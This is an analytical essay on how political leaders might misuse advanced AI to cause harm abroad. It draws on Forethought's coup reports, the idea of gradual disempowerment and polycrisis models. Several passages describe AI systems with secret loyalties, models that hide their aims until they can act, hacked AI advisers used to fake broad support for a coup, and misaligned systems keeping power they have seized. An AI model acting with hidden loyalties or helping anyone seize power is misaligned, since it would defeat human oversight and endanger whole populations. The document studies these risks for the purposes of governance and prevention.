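# Misuse of advanced AI by political leaders and the risk of cross-border harm

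## From a leader's decision to harm in another country

The misuse of advanced AI by political leaders is a topic in AI governance, and it also draws on international relations and law. It concerns the harm that a president, prime minister or dictator with powerful AI could do to people in other countries through malice, recklessness or misjudgement. States already have some of the relevant tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, found that state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their hacking operations. Militaries also use AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares how future American officers and civilians treat machine advice, cites the United States' use of AI to speed up targeting in its war against Iran. Neither example shows who in government decided what, or how much harm the AI added. Much of the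 debate is about these two questions and about systems more capable than today's.

### Terms

A political leader is the person who in practice holds the highest power of decision in a state, whether or not they were elected. That person may not hold the formal title. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a data set of leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. It counts as leader whoever actually exercised power, usually the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state. The data set lists Rafael Trujillo as leader of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942 because he still ran the country, although he did not formally hold the presidency.

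Misuse here means any use of AI that harms others through intent, recklessness or disregard. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word more narrowly, for people who intentionally deploy AI to cause harm, and they count nation states among the possible culprits. Their definition leaves out a leader who meant no harm but did not try to find out who would get hurt. The wider definition is more useful because recklessness can be as dangerous as malice, as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) observe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. It includes uses that domestic law permits, since leaders often help write that law and the foreigners it exposes to harm have no vote on it. An honest mistake made with care is not misuse in this sense, though it can do the same damage.

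Advanced AI means general-purpose systems that match or exceed skilled people at many tasks, together with specialised systems of similar effect in war, hacking or surveillance. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. Because this boundary moves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led jointly by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size. The report acknowledges the dangers of military AI but excludes them from its scope, so they are missing from its list of the most pressing risks. Compute is the expensive hardware and processing time that developers need to train and run these models. The *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is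 already more than many governments can afford.

Cross-border harm is death, injury, loss or repression suffered outside the state whose leader took the decision. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, by the UN's International Law Commission, define a narrower concept, transboundary harm, as harm in any place under another state's control, "whether or not the States concerned share a common border". That part suits AI well, because malware can spread between countries that are far apart. But the articles apply only to activities that international law does not prohibit, and only to harm through physical consequences. They therefore exclude an illegal invasion and the intimidation of an exile by text message.

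Harm can also reach a country indirectly, through contagion, which is the spread of harm from one country to others through a traceable channel such as refugees, arms, prices, malware or imitation. The channel has to be traceable because two neighbouring wars do not prove that one caused the other. Wars cluster partly because poverty and weak government do. Black (2012), in *The Spread of Violent Civil Conflict*, therefore counted a case only where fighting in one state made a causal contribution to civil war in another. He found 84 between 1946 and 2007. In most of these cases, a government had deliberately contributed to the spread, for example by expelling fighters or sponsoring rebels abroad. Salehyan and Gleditsch point to refugee flows, which can carry arms, combatants and ideas, though they add that the vast majority of refugees never take part in violence. Vision of Humanity's *How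 conflicts spread* drops the comparison with infection because so much depends on the choices of states and armed groups and on the strength of institutions in neighbouring countries. Governments therefore play a large part in contagion, though whether a different leader would have chosen differently is a separate question.

### Two dangers of another kind

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" to describe AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Such systems might do damage that nobody ordered. When a leader misuses AI, by contrast, the system does what the leader wants. Research that makes AI more obedient therefore reduces the danger of loss of control but may do nothing for the victims of a leader's harmful orders.

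Bystanders may find it hard to tell a leader's misuse of AI from an AI system acting on its own. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping AI in line with human interests. Christiano imagined a government taking drastic steps to shut down an AI system that was working against it. He said a person on the street would not know whether AI had caused the trouble or a government was abusing AI. The same disaster can also involve both. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), heads of state show toughness during negotiations by writing stricter defence policies directly into their drone fleets. They keep the policies because backing down would look weak to their constituents. People make every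 choice until the last stage, when the automated forces escalate into a world war.

Criminals and companies can also misuse AI, but a leader has a state's army, intelligence services and treasury, and often has influence over the prosecutors who would otherwise investigate. Leaders may also have better access to the strongest systems. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours expects large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China to control these systems, and thinks it less likely that terrorists or rogue states will get AI that can design new weapons. It cites a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 AI researchers how much various scenarios concerned them. Authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations were a substantial or extreme concern for 73%, and the same share were as concerned about dangerous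 groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses. The survey did not distinguish between concern that an outcome would be especially bad and concern that it was especially likely, and its question about rulers covered only harm to their own populations.

### The chain

Suppose that a president wants to take a gas field off a neighbour's coast before an election. That motive is the first step towards harm. The president must then command a capability that could achieve the goal, such as a drone fleet and a hacking unit that works with a frontier model. At home, generals may object to the plan, the finance minister to its cost, and voters to soldiers' deaths. These people are part of the domestic audience, which can punish or remove a leader for a decision. A personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person controls the army, party and bureaucracy, has almost no such audience.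 If the president overcomes the resistance or never meets it, the attack goes ahead. The neighbour's port shuts and its power fails, leaving hospitals on generators. The last step is contagion, in which the harm spreads to other countries. A few weeks later, for example, bread costs more in a country that used to import its grain through the port.

The chain can break at any link. Many leaders lack the means to take what they want. A company may refuse to supply its model, a general may resign, or the attack may fail. Assessing AI's role also means identifying the link at which it made a difference. If the president would have sent crewed aircraft anyway, on the same day and with the same result, AI had little to do with the harm.

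### An illustration in numbers

A simple inequality shows how the links fit together. It is an illustration only: nobody has measured these quantities, and leaders do not decide by doing sums like this one. A leader acts when

pV > sD + aF

On the left, p is the leader's estimate of the chance of success and V is what the leader gains from success. On the right, D is the cost to the leader's own country and s is the share of that cost that the leader personally bears, through lost office, lost money or worse. F is the harm abroad and a is the weight the leader gives it, which is zero for a leader who cares nothing for foreigners.

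If p = 0.5, V = 10, D = 20, s = 0.4 and a = 0, the expected gain is 5 and the cost the leader feels is 8, so the leader does not act. If automation then halves D, perhaps because drones replace soldiers, the felt cost falls to 4 and the leader acts. Because a = 0, both decisions would be the same whether F were 1 or 1,000,000.

| Case | Gain (pV) | Felt cost (sD + aF) | Does the leader act? |
|---|---|---|---|
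| Starting values | 5 | 8 | No |
| Automation halves D to 10 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| D is 10, F is 100 and a is 0.02 | 5 | 6 | No |
| D is back at 20, p rises to 0.9, a is 0 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| D is 20, p is 0.5, s falls to 0.2, a is 0 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

With these invented numbers, a leader who counts foreign harm at a fiftieth of its size decides against causing it. When the harm is large, very little concern can be enough to deter a leader. The last two rows show that greater confidence or better personal protection, and not only D, can tip the decision toward causing harm.

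The idea behind the inequality has a proper model in economics. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, imagine two countries of known wealth. A war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner then takes a fraction G of the loser's. The leader's political bias, B, is the leader's share of the spoils divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. In the version where a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined wealth, its leader wants war only if

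(B − 1) × G × r > C

where r is the other country's share of that combined wealth. An unbiased leader has a B of 1, which makes the left side zero, so such a leader never wants war. Between two equally rich countries, with a tenth of each one's wealth destroyed and a fifth of the loser's up for grabs, B has to be above 2. The leader's slice of the winnings must be more than twice as large as the leader's slice of the risk.

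In their model, a leader can also be more cautious than the public. Bias can fall below 1, as it may for a politician who expects to lose office after a lost war and so gives the losses extra weight. A country can also profit from a moderately biased leader, because other countries will pay to avoid a fight, so the public may have its own reasons for choosing one. The attacker's calculation leaves out the suffering of the country under attack and counts that country's wealth only as a prize, which amounts to setting *a* at zero.

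### Which terms AI could move

AI seems most likely to lower D, the cost at home. In the drone scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, governments promote machine warfare as a way to save lives and money, and people with no relatives at the front have less reason to protest. But AI can also raise D, because a neighbour with capable AI of its own might respond to an attack by shutting down the attacker's banks.

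AI could lower s by helping a leader watch opponents and flood the country with propaganda. It could raise s if automated systems record who ordered what. Leaders also vary widely in how much they stand to lose. Goemans and colleagues found that about 75% of leaders suffered no exile, prison or death in the year after they left power. Among those whom domestic opponents had removed by irregular means, such as a coup or a revolt, only about 20% escaped all three. A dictator may therefore be less likely to lose power than a prime minister but have far more to fear from losing it, so it is unclear which of them has the higher s.

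AI's effect on p depends on whether it changes the real odds or only the leader's opinion of them. Better intelligence might lead an overconfident president to decide against a war, but trusting an AI system too readily might make a president more willing to start one. The other side will also have AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* left open whether attackers or defenders gain more from it in cyberattacks. The effect on V is even more speculative. A rival's data centres might become worth fighting over, or growth at home might make a gas field seem less worth seizing.

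Precise weapons could reduce F, the harm abroad, and malware that spreads past its target could increase it, but neither affects the decision while a is zero. An AI adviser might bring F to a leader's attention by estimating civilian deaths before an attack, but early evidence on what such an adviser would stress is not very encouraging. *The Prompt War* (2025) had an AI model score possible military interventions under varying conditions. Domestic support and the chance of victory affected the scores most. Humanitarian harm mattered less, and among the negative consequences, the model reacted most strongly to international condemnation. In the inequality's terms, the scores depended mainly on p and D. Newer models may weigh these factors differently, and a leader can ignore any of them. A more reliable way to make F count is for other countries to respond with sanctions or retaliation, because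 the harm abroad then adds to D.

Views of the danger fall into three groups. One group thinks AI will do the work of the soldiers and officials who can now refuse an order, which would shrink D and s together and might allow an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of power in which machines replace human supporters. Another puts less weight on the individual leader, because it expects rivalry between states, accidents or uncontrolled AI to do the damage whoever is in office. The third wants democracies to stay ahead in AI so that worse governments do not, but countries without advanced AI object that they bear F whoever is ahead. Some observers inside the leading democracies also have doubts. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes the AI company Anthropic's warning seriously but says it should not be used as cover for entrenching American labs or escalating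 rivalry with Beijing. The groups disagree partly about facts, including whether the person in office changes what a state does, how far harm from leaders' decisions has spread in the past, and which leaders can command the strongest systems. They also disagree about what AI adds to war, hacking, repression abroad and a leader's own judgement, and about who could stop a leader who meant to go ahead.

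## The view that AI frees leaders from the people who can refuse them

A president who orders an attack on a neighbour needs pilots, officials to move money and workers to supply fuel, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. They note that even dictators rely on soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out policies and a large workforce to produce wealth, so some power stays spread through society whatever the constitution says. AI that could do all of this work would let a leader govern and fight without anyone else's agreement.

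The people closest to a ruler can remove him as well as refuse him. Armitage (2026), in *Regime Fragility in the United States*, writes that insiders brought down two-thirds of the dictators in data from the political scientist Milan Svolik. A dictator therefore has some reason to avoid a foreign adventure that would ruin his generals. That reason would weaken if, as Forethought fears, a ruler who had used AI to take power could then replace even close allies with machines. In the inequality, s, the leader's own share of the cost at home, would fall towards zero.

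80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, also by Hadshar, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Whoever leads an organisation of that size has to convince the staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. A small group with an AI workforce could skip that step, and the groups with the best AI would gain most.

### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

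Forethought's April 2025 report names three developments that would make coups easier. All three depend on AI much more capable than the systems of that time, and two also depend on governments or armies using such AI.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it obeys one person or small group instead of the law or the institution it serves. Developers could design a system to be loyal in this way, whereas a leader has to earn a general's loyalty and can lose it. Forethought does not expect developers to do this by default, because they will face pressure to build systems that follow the law. But a head of state has the authority to push the other way. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, without anyone necessarily planning a coup. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Under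 pressure to deploy quickly, the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders.

Better training might not solve the problem, because people disagree about how AI should behave. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim to be acting lawfully, and a system that always obeys the president can help the president overthrow the court. A system that makes its own judgement might refuse a lawful order during a war, and commanders may not want weapons that do that. In 2025, according to Forethought, military AI systems simply followed instructions and left legality to human operators, but this protects the public only while there are human operators.

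An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its institution while furthering somebody else's aims. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are the most likely culprits, but a government official or a foreign power could also be responsible. In the case of a foreign power, one country's leader could gain influence over another country's ministries or weapons. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and it would have been very hard to hide it in a prominent system. The worry is about a time when AI does most AI development and outside auditors have weaker tools than the company they are checking. Detection will improve too, and Forethought does not claim to know whether it will be ahead of concealment.

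A leader may not need loyal AI in the army or the civil service if hardly anyone else has equally capable AI. When many groups have it, they can keep each other in check. Forethought expects access to narrow because training costs are rising, a project that automates its own research could pull far ahead of its competitors, and a government might merge the leading projects to keep them secure. Access could also narrow inside a project once AI has replaced most of the researchers who now need to use the best models. A head of state could demand access on grounds of national security, and employees would find that hard to prevent. The advantage could be enormous, since Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies around the clock, provided that AI had become as efficient as the human brain. Which leaders could command such a workforce depends on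 who controls the companies and the computing hardware.

The three developments also reinforce each other. A head of state with exclusive access to a very capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, and then whether those systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

### A calculation about refusal

Suppose an order needs 100 helpers, each has a 5% chance of refusing regardless of what the others do, and a single refusal stops the order. The order then has about a 0.6% chance of going through (0.95^100). If AI takes over the work of 95 helpers, that chance rises to about 77% (0.95^5), even though the remaining five are no more obedient than before. A leader who needs only five people can also be choosier about them. If each of the five has only a 1% chance of refusing, the order has about a 95% chance of going through.

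These probabilities are invented, and the calculation makes refusal look more powerful than it often is, because leaders can replace people who say no. If a leader needs 100 helpers and can ask 110, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, enough will agree about 98% of the time. One refusal therefore matters most when the person is hard to replace or warns the public. Otherwise, many people have to refuse at once to stop the leader.

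Refusals tend to come all at once, so it is wrong to assume that people decide independently. A lieutenant with orders to occupy the parliament will want to know what the other units are doing, because joining a coup that fails can be as dangerous as opposing one that succeeds. Forethought argues that coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Elsewhere, plotters often succeed by making their victory look inevitable, which discourages resistance.

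The table shows how much this matters. In every row, each helper has a 5% overall chance of refusing, and one refusal still stops the order. In the middle row, 90% of the time the helpers expect the order to succeed, and each has only a 0.5% chance of refusing. The other 10% of the time, they expect it to fail, and each has a 45.5% chance of refusing.

| How the helpers decide | Order succeeds with 100 helpers | Order succeeds with 5 helpers |
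|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 77% |
| Partly on a shared expectation | 55% | 88% |
| All together | 95% | 95% |

When people act together, a large number of helpers protects the public much less than the simple calculation suggests, so replacing them with AI also changes less. What the helpers expect matters more than how many there are. In a stable democracy nearly all of them expect a coup to fail, and a president who cannot count on one battalion probably cannot count on any. AI could change that by giving the president a first force that acts regardless of what anyone expects. The human soldiers would then have to decide whether to resist a coup already under way, rather than whether to start one. AI could also change expectations directly. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI system that most of the officer corps relies on for advice, and use it to tell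 everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support.

Copies of one AI model are likely to behave much more alike than soldiers do, which puts them near the bottom row of the table. A thousand drones running the same model provide roughly one chance of refusal in total. The whole force will refuse to take part in a coup if the developers have trained the model well enough to do so, and may obey otherwise.

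### Taking power by force

Forethought describes four ways to turn an automated military against its own state. Designers might build the systems to obey one person even when that person's orders break the law, or the systems might be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else might seize some of the systems and disable others. Or someone might build a new force in secret, using AI for design and manufacturing that would once have needed thousands of employees who might have revealed the project.

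Heads of state are particularly well placed to use the first method, since many of them formally head the armed forces and have a legitimate reason to ask for obedient weapons. They could also abuse military procurement to build a personal guard. A company's chief executive would have to use one of the less open methods.

Forethought expects competition between armies to wear down their caution about handing weapons to machines that might overthrow the government. If AI speeds up military research, a country that waits could fall hopelessly behind, while the risk of a coup will still sound theoretical. A plotter would not need a fully automated army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some successful coups in history used only a few battalions, which kept the others from intervening. The argument does require robots or drones that can completely replace soldiers in at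 least a few units, because if a drone still depends on a human crew for maintenance, fuel and targets, that crew can refuse.

### Removing the checks one at a time

A head of state can also remove the checks on their power without robot soldiers, by working within the political system. Political scientists call this backsliding. In extreme cases it ends in an executive coup, in which the leader dissolves or ignores the legislature.

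Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. A tax authority may be entitled to audit every critic of the president but have only enough inspectors for a few. Cheap AI labour would lift that limit, and Forethought expects it to make selective prosecution and surveillance much easier. Officials also resist orders they dislike by delaying or reporting them. A leader who replaced those officials with loyal AI would remove this resistance, and the loss would be most serious in bodies such as electoral commissions that exist to restrain the executive. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable to their citizens than those funded by taxes, and revenue from AI companies could have the same effect.

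One of the report's scenarios connects this domestic route with danger abroad. A head of state uses AI to carry out a devastating cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The scenario stops at the end of the legislature, but the foreign power would also be falsely accused of an act of war and might face retaliation.

Backsliding may happen even if no leader sets out to seize power. 80,000 Hours describes two other forces that could work alongside deliberate power grabs. Some people or companies could grow so rich from AI that they could influence or bypass institutions. Most citizens could also lose the ability to understand what was happening, for example because the AI systems they asked about politics came from the companies that benefited. The experts it consulted disagreed about which of the three mattered most. In a December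 2025 interview with Qureshi, a podcast host, Hadshar described a version in which elections continue and voters choose whoever offers the most material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs decides American foreign policy behind the scenes, according to the transcript from 80,000 Hours. The president would then no longer be the political leader in the sense used here, because somebody else would make the real decisions.

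80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. Competition could keep strong models available to ordinary people, automated research might not give anyone a runaway lead, and AI might make governments more transparent. The organisation worries that the change could come too fast for institutions to adapt.

### From one state to others

A coup harms people abroad only if the new ruler does something to them. The simplest possibility is an ordinary war with fewer obstacles. Soldiers who refuse to fire on their own citizens may also refuse to fire on foreign ones, but an automated force loyal only to the leader would obey either order. Even an elected president who stayed within the constitution would have fewer people to persuade before sending such a force across a border.

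Forethought argues that a coup could be a step towards ruling the world. Very rapid progress in AI might give one country such extreme dominance over all the others that whoever seized it could in effect seize the rest. Forethought named the United States as the country at the frontier in 2025, and China as a possible successor. *AI-enabled coups*, a companion post by one of the researchers, suggests that someone who wanted to take over the world might do best to start with a coup in the leading AI country and "go from there to world domination".

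Every other state would still have its own army, and some have nuclear weapons, so this argument depends on how large the country's lead in AI is. In the discussion under the post, a defender of the claim suggested that a country with a big lead and AI good enough for a coup would soon be able to end the international race too, but conceded that the argument fails if the race is very tight. 80,000 Hours is more cautious. It says that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so there might still be a "long path" between seizing one government and controlling everything.

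This could happen without much fighting. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, the American economy triples by 2035 while other countries stagnate. An American council of officials and AI executives then decides, among other things, which countries receive help with AI. Foreigners have no vote on the council and few ways to put pressure on it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* similarly argued that if a lawful government had AI strong enough to control the world, everyone outside that country would have no say, even without a coup. This is awkward for the coup literature, because most of the safeguards it proposes would protect the leading country's citizens first.

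A leader who did without human helpers would also have fewer people to supervise the AI. Another contributor to the same discussion argued that most people would oppose a coup, so the plotter could not easily use them to control the AI systems and would have to trust those systems to hand over the power the systems had seized. Misaligned systems, which do not share the aims of the people directing them, might keep that power, though the leader's victims might be no better off as a result.

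### How likely is the extreme outcome?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, November 2026) puts the overall chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

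Heads of government play a part in most of this risk. Torges gives the highest probabilities to two routes. An autocracy could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the head of a democratic government could join forces with a top AI company. Torges gives about 8% to the routes that rely on a company leader alone. The main obstacle on those routes is the company's home government, which can watch the company's growing power and intervene.

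The argument about refusal applies differently to the two largest routes. An autocrat already in power may not need a coup, and fewer people at home can block him. A democratic leader needs the company's cooperation, and its executives and engineers can refuse, at least until AI has replaced the engineers. So even in this forecast, the outcome could depend heavily on whether a few people cooperate.

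The figures are weak evidence, and Torges is open about why. The ranges are wide, and the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. The condition about alignment also matters a great deal. For someone who saw an even chance that both conditions would hold, the 23% would contribute only about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk, on top of any risk they expected if the conditions failed. The estimate also covers only an extreme outcome, so it leaves out most of what could go wrong. A president who used AI to conquer one neighbour and then stopped would not count towards the 23%.

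Torges published the estimates in Forethought's newsletter, and Hadshar co-wrote both the coup report and the 80,000 Hours profile. When these works agree, it is partly because they come from the same small circle of people, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

### Rulers who want to do harm

The argument so far is about what a leader could get away with, and it applies to well-meaning and cruel leaders alike. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on the cruel ones. It concentrates on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Most people have a little of some of these traits, and Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" only for people with very high levels.

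They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all showed such traits and were directly involved in several of the worst atrocities in history, including the Holocaust, the Great Terror and the Great Leap Forward. People with these traits may be over-represented among leaders, because they crave power and because some of the traits help them get it. Others may not notice the traits in time. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he did not think he himself was wrong about Stalin.

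Advanced technology could make a malevolent ruler more dangerous in several ways. Psychopathic traits are associated with extreme risk-taking, so a malevolent leader in charge of a powerful AI project would be more likely to ignore warning signs. Such leaders are also likely to make threats more readily and be less interested in bargaining, which would make international conflicts more likely to escalate. And a ruler who had obedient AI and needed no allies would have nobody to restrain any sadistic tendencies. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent rulers to broader dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak". They also acknowledge a bias in the historical record, since biographers may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good.

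An important objection is that circumstances and ideology explain atrocities better than a ruler's personality does. Unstable countries without the rule of law favour people who are willing to murder their rivals, so the conditions that bring cruel rulers to power may also cause the atrocities. Power may also corrupt people who were fairly decent when they gained it. Fascism and violent communism motivated millions of people, most of whom had no personality disorder. Althaus and Baumann accept much of this, and think that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities.

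They reply that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. That is a reason to spend effort on personality, but it does not show that personality causes atrocities. They also cite studies in which people with dark traits were more drawn to extremism and political violence, which suggests that ideology and personality are hard to separate. But the studies measured attitudes, mostly among people who were not rulers. Finally, they compare atrocities to murder, which psychopathy strongly predicts even though social conditions affect the murder rate. But a murderer can act alone, while a ruler who wants a massacre has until now needed thousands of people to take part.

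The strongest part of the reply may be its comparison of leaders of the same state. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that the individual leader matters. However, the Soviet Union of 1985 differed greatly from that of 1937, and three leaders are too few to separate the effect of the person from that of the period. Statistical studies of many leaders can separate them somewhat better.

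Even if circumstances explain most past atrocities, they may explain less of future ones. Those circumstances included the people whose cooperation a ruler needed, such as officers who could mutiny, clerks who could deliberately lose files, and colleagues who could remove the ruler from power. If AI replaces these people, both cruel and kind rulers would face much less resistance in turning their wishes into policy. Rivalry with other states would remain, however, and might push both kinds of ruler towards the same decisions.

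## The views that put less weight on individual leaders

Several researchers accept that AI could do enormous harm through governments but doubt that a leader's character or plans explain much of it. They point instead to competition between states, problems that make each other worse, or how slowly organisations change.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone plotting to take it. Elections give states one reason to look after people, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that states' need for people's labour, taxes and military service may matter more. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army drawn from the whole population has a reason to extend political rights.

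AI could end governments' need for their citizens' cooperation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits, like one funded by oil, would have less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. Automated police, with no relatives in the crowd, might be able to break up a protest before it grew. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI of their own.

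Governments would make these changes one at a time, and each might seem sensible. Forethought expects competition to drive the process in armies, and Kulveit and colleagues extend this to economic planning and regulation. Officials who resisted the changes would eventually lose their positions to others who accepted them. AI administrators would also be cheaper and more consistent. For a while, crime might fall, services might improve and elections might continue as usual, even as voters and politicians were losing control over what the government did.

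Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on the state to protect people from the economy, or on the economy to protect them from the state, could backfire. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping this process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

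Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, and a war would cut their earnings by a tenth. The war would cost the government 8% of its revenue. If taxes on work supplied only 10% of revenue, the same war would cost it 1%, although the workers would lose just as much. Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about what states do to their own citizens, but this example suggests that foreigners could suffer too, because the government would have less financial reason to avoid attacking them.

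The main reply is that competition still acts through people's decisions. A head of government approves the budget for an automated army and decides whether human officers keep a veto. Rulers may also have their own reasons to automate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves observe that AI officials do not build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to states that want control. A ruler who wanted that control might automate the civil service even without a rival.

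Much therefore depends on how much a state that waits would lose to its competitors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to think that even a small advantage could be hard to give up, because a gap in growth rates compounds. If one of two equal economies grows at 3% a year and the other at 2%, the first will be about a third larger after thirty years. That is a serious disadvantage, but the slower country would have several leaders in that time, and each could choose differently. If waiting meant losing a war within five years, a leader would have almost no choice. Comparing how quickly similar states automate under different leaders would help show which case is closer to the truth.

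Critics also question whether the process would go as far as Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing work to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they keep real decision rights and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A leader could do a lot to protect or dismantle those institutions. Farrell and Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that even AI with general human-level intelligence would make a "truly post-human bureaucracy" possible. If they are right, rulers will still need officials, which also weakens the argument about AI-enabled coups.

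### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how AI might cause a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. In his model, AI causes several different harms whose combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects. Together they destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

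The individual harms are familiar ones, such as disinformation, hacking, job losses, accidents and the concentration of wealth and power. A country can usually survive any of them. The WannaCry cyberattack, for instance, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Bales's concern is that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest, and he gives four ways in which this could happen:

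- **Inequality causes unrest.** When the gap between rich and poor widens, more people try to join the elite. Those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from a resentful public, and the conflict weakens the state.
- **Crises use up money and staff.** At the peaks of the Covid pandemic, Britain's health systems had little capacity left for anything else.
- **Rich people can buy protection.** Someone with access to a private hospital has less reason to worry when a cyberattack closes the public one, and people like this hold much of the power to act.
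- **Disinformation prevents agreement.** People who cannot agree on what is happening will struggle to agree on what to do.

For example, suppose a country can repair 10 units of damage a year and faces three moderate harms that each do 8. Any one alone would leave no lasting damage, but all three in the same year would do 24 units and leave 14 unrepaired. If unrest and disinformation also reduced the country's capacity for repair to 6, 18 units would go unrepaired.

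Harms can also reinforce themselves. Disinformation might disrupt the economy and put people out of work, which might make them more receptive to disinformation. If each round did half as much damage as the one before, the total would be twice the damage of the first round, and if each did nine-tenths as much, it would be ten times. Bales worries most about feedback loops that fade slowly or not at all.

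No leader has to intend any of this, but leaders could still matter in the later stages. Bales describes three routes to catastrophe. In one, power becomes extremely concentrated, and autocrats with automated armies and surveillance could be among those who gain control. In another, competing AI systems make most of the important decisions and nobody is in charge. In the third, AI systems seize power from a society too weak to stop them. Leaders matter less at the start partly because Bales assumes that nobody can yet defy the rest of the world with impunity, an assumption he later drops. His model therefore shows how a catastrophe could begin without a dominant leader, but not that leaders are unimportant.

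A single leader could also cause several of the harms at once, for example by ordering propaganda, hacking and surveillance against a neighbour that was already short of money and doctors. The neighbour's own leader would then decide where to send what remained of both, and could do it well or badly.

Bales aims only to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways things might go better, such as a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, or AI that helps defenders more than hackers, so his argument can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers could get better evidence by studying whether countries hit by several AI-related harms recover more slowly than their experience with each harm separately would predict.

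### The speed of organisations

In the disempowerment argument, competition leaves states little choice but to hand work to AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) stress how hard it is to hand over work quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, their essay announcing the new non-profit research organisation STABL, sets out its position. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving fast, but they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves.

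Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove these obstacles and with people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They would ask how to make drug testing faster and more efficient. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed part of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the decision to adopt them. Each happens at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

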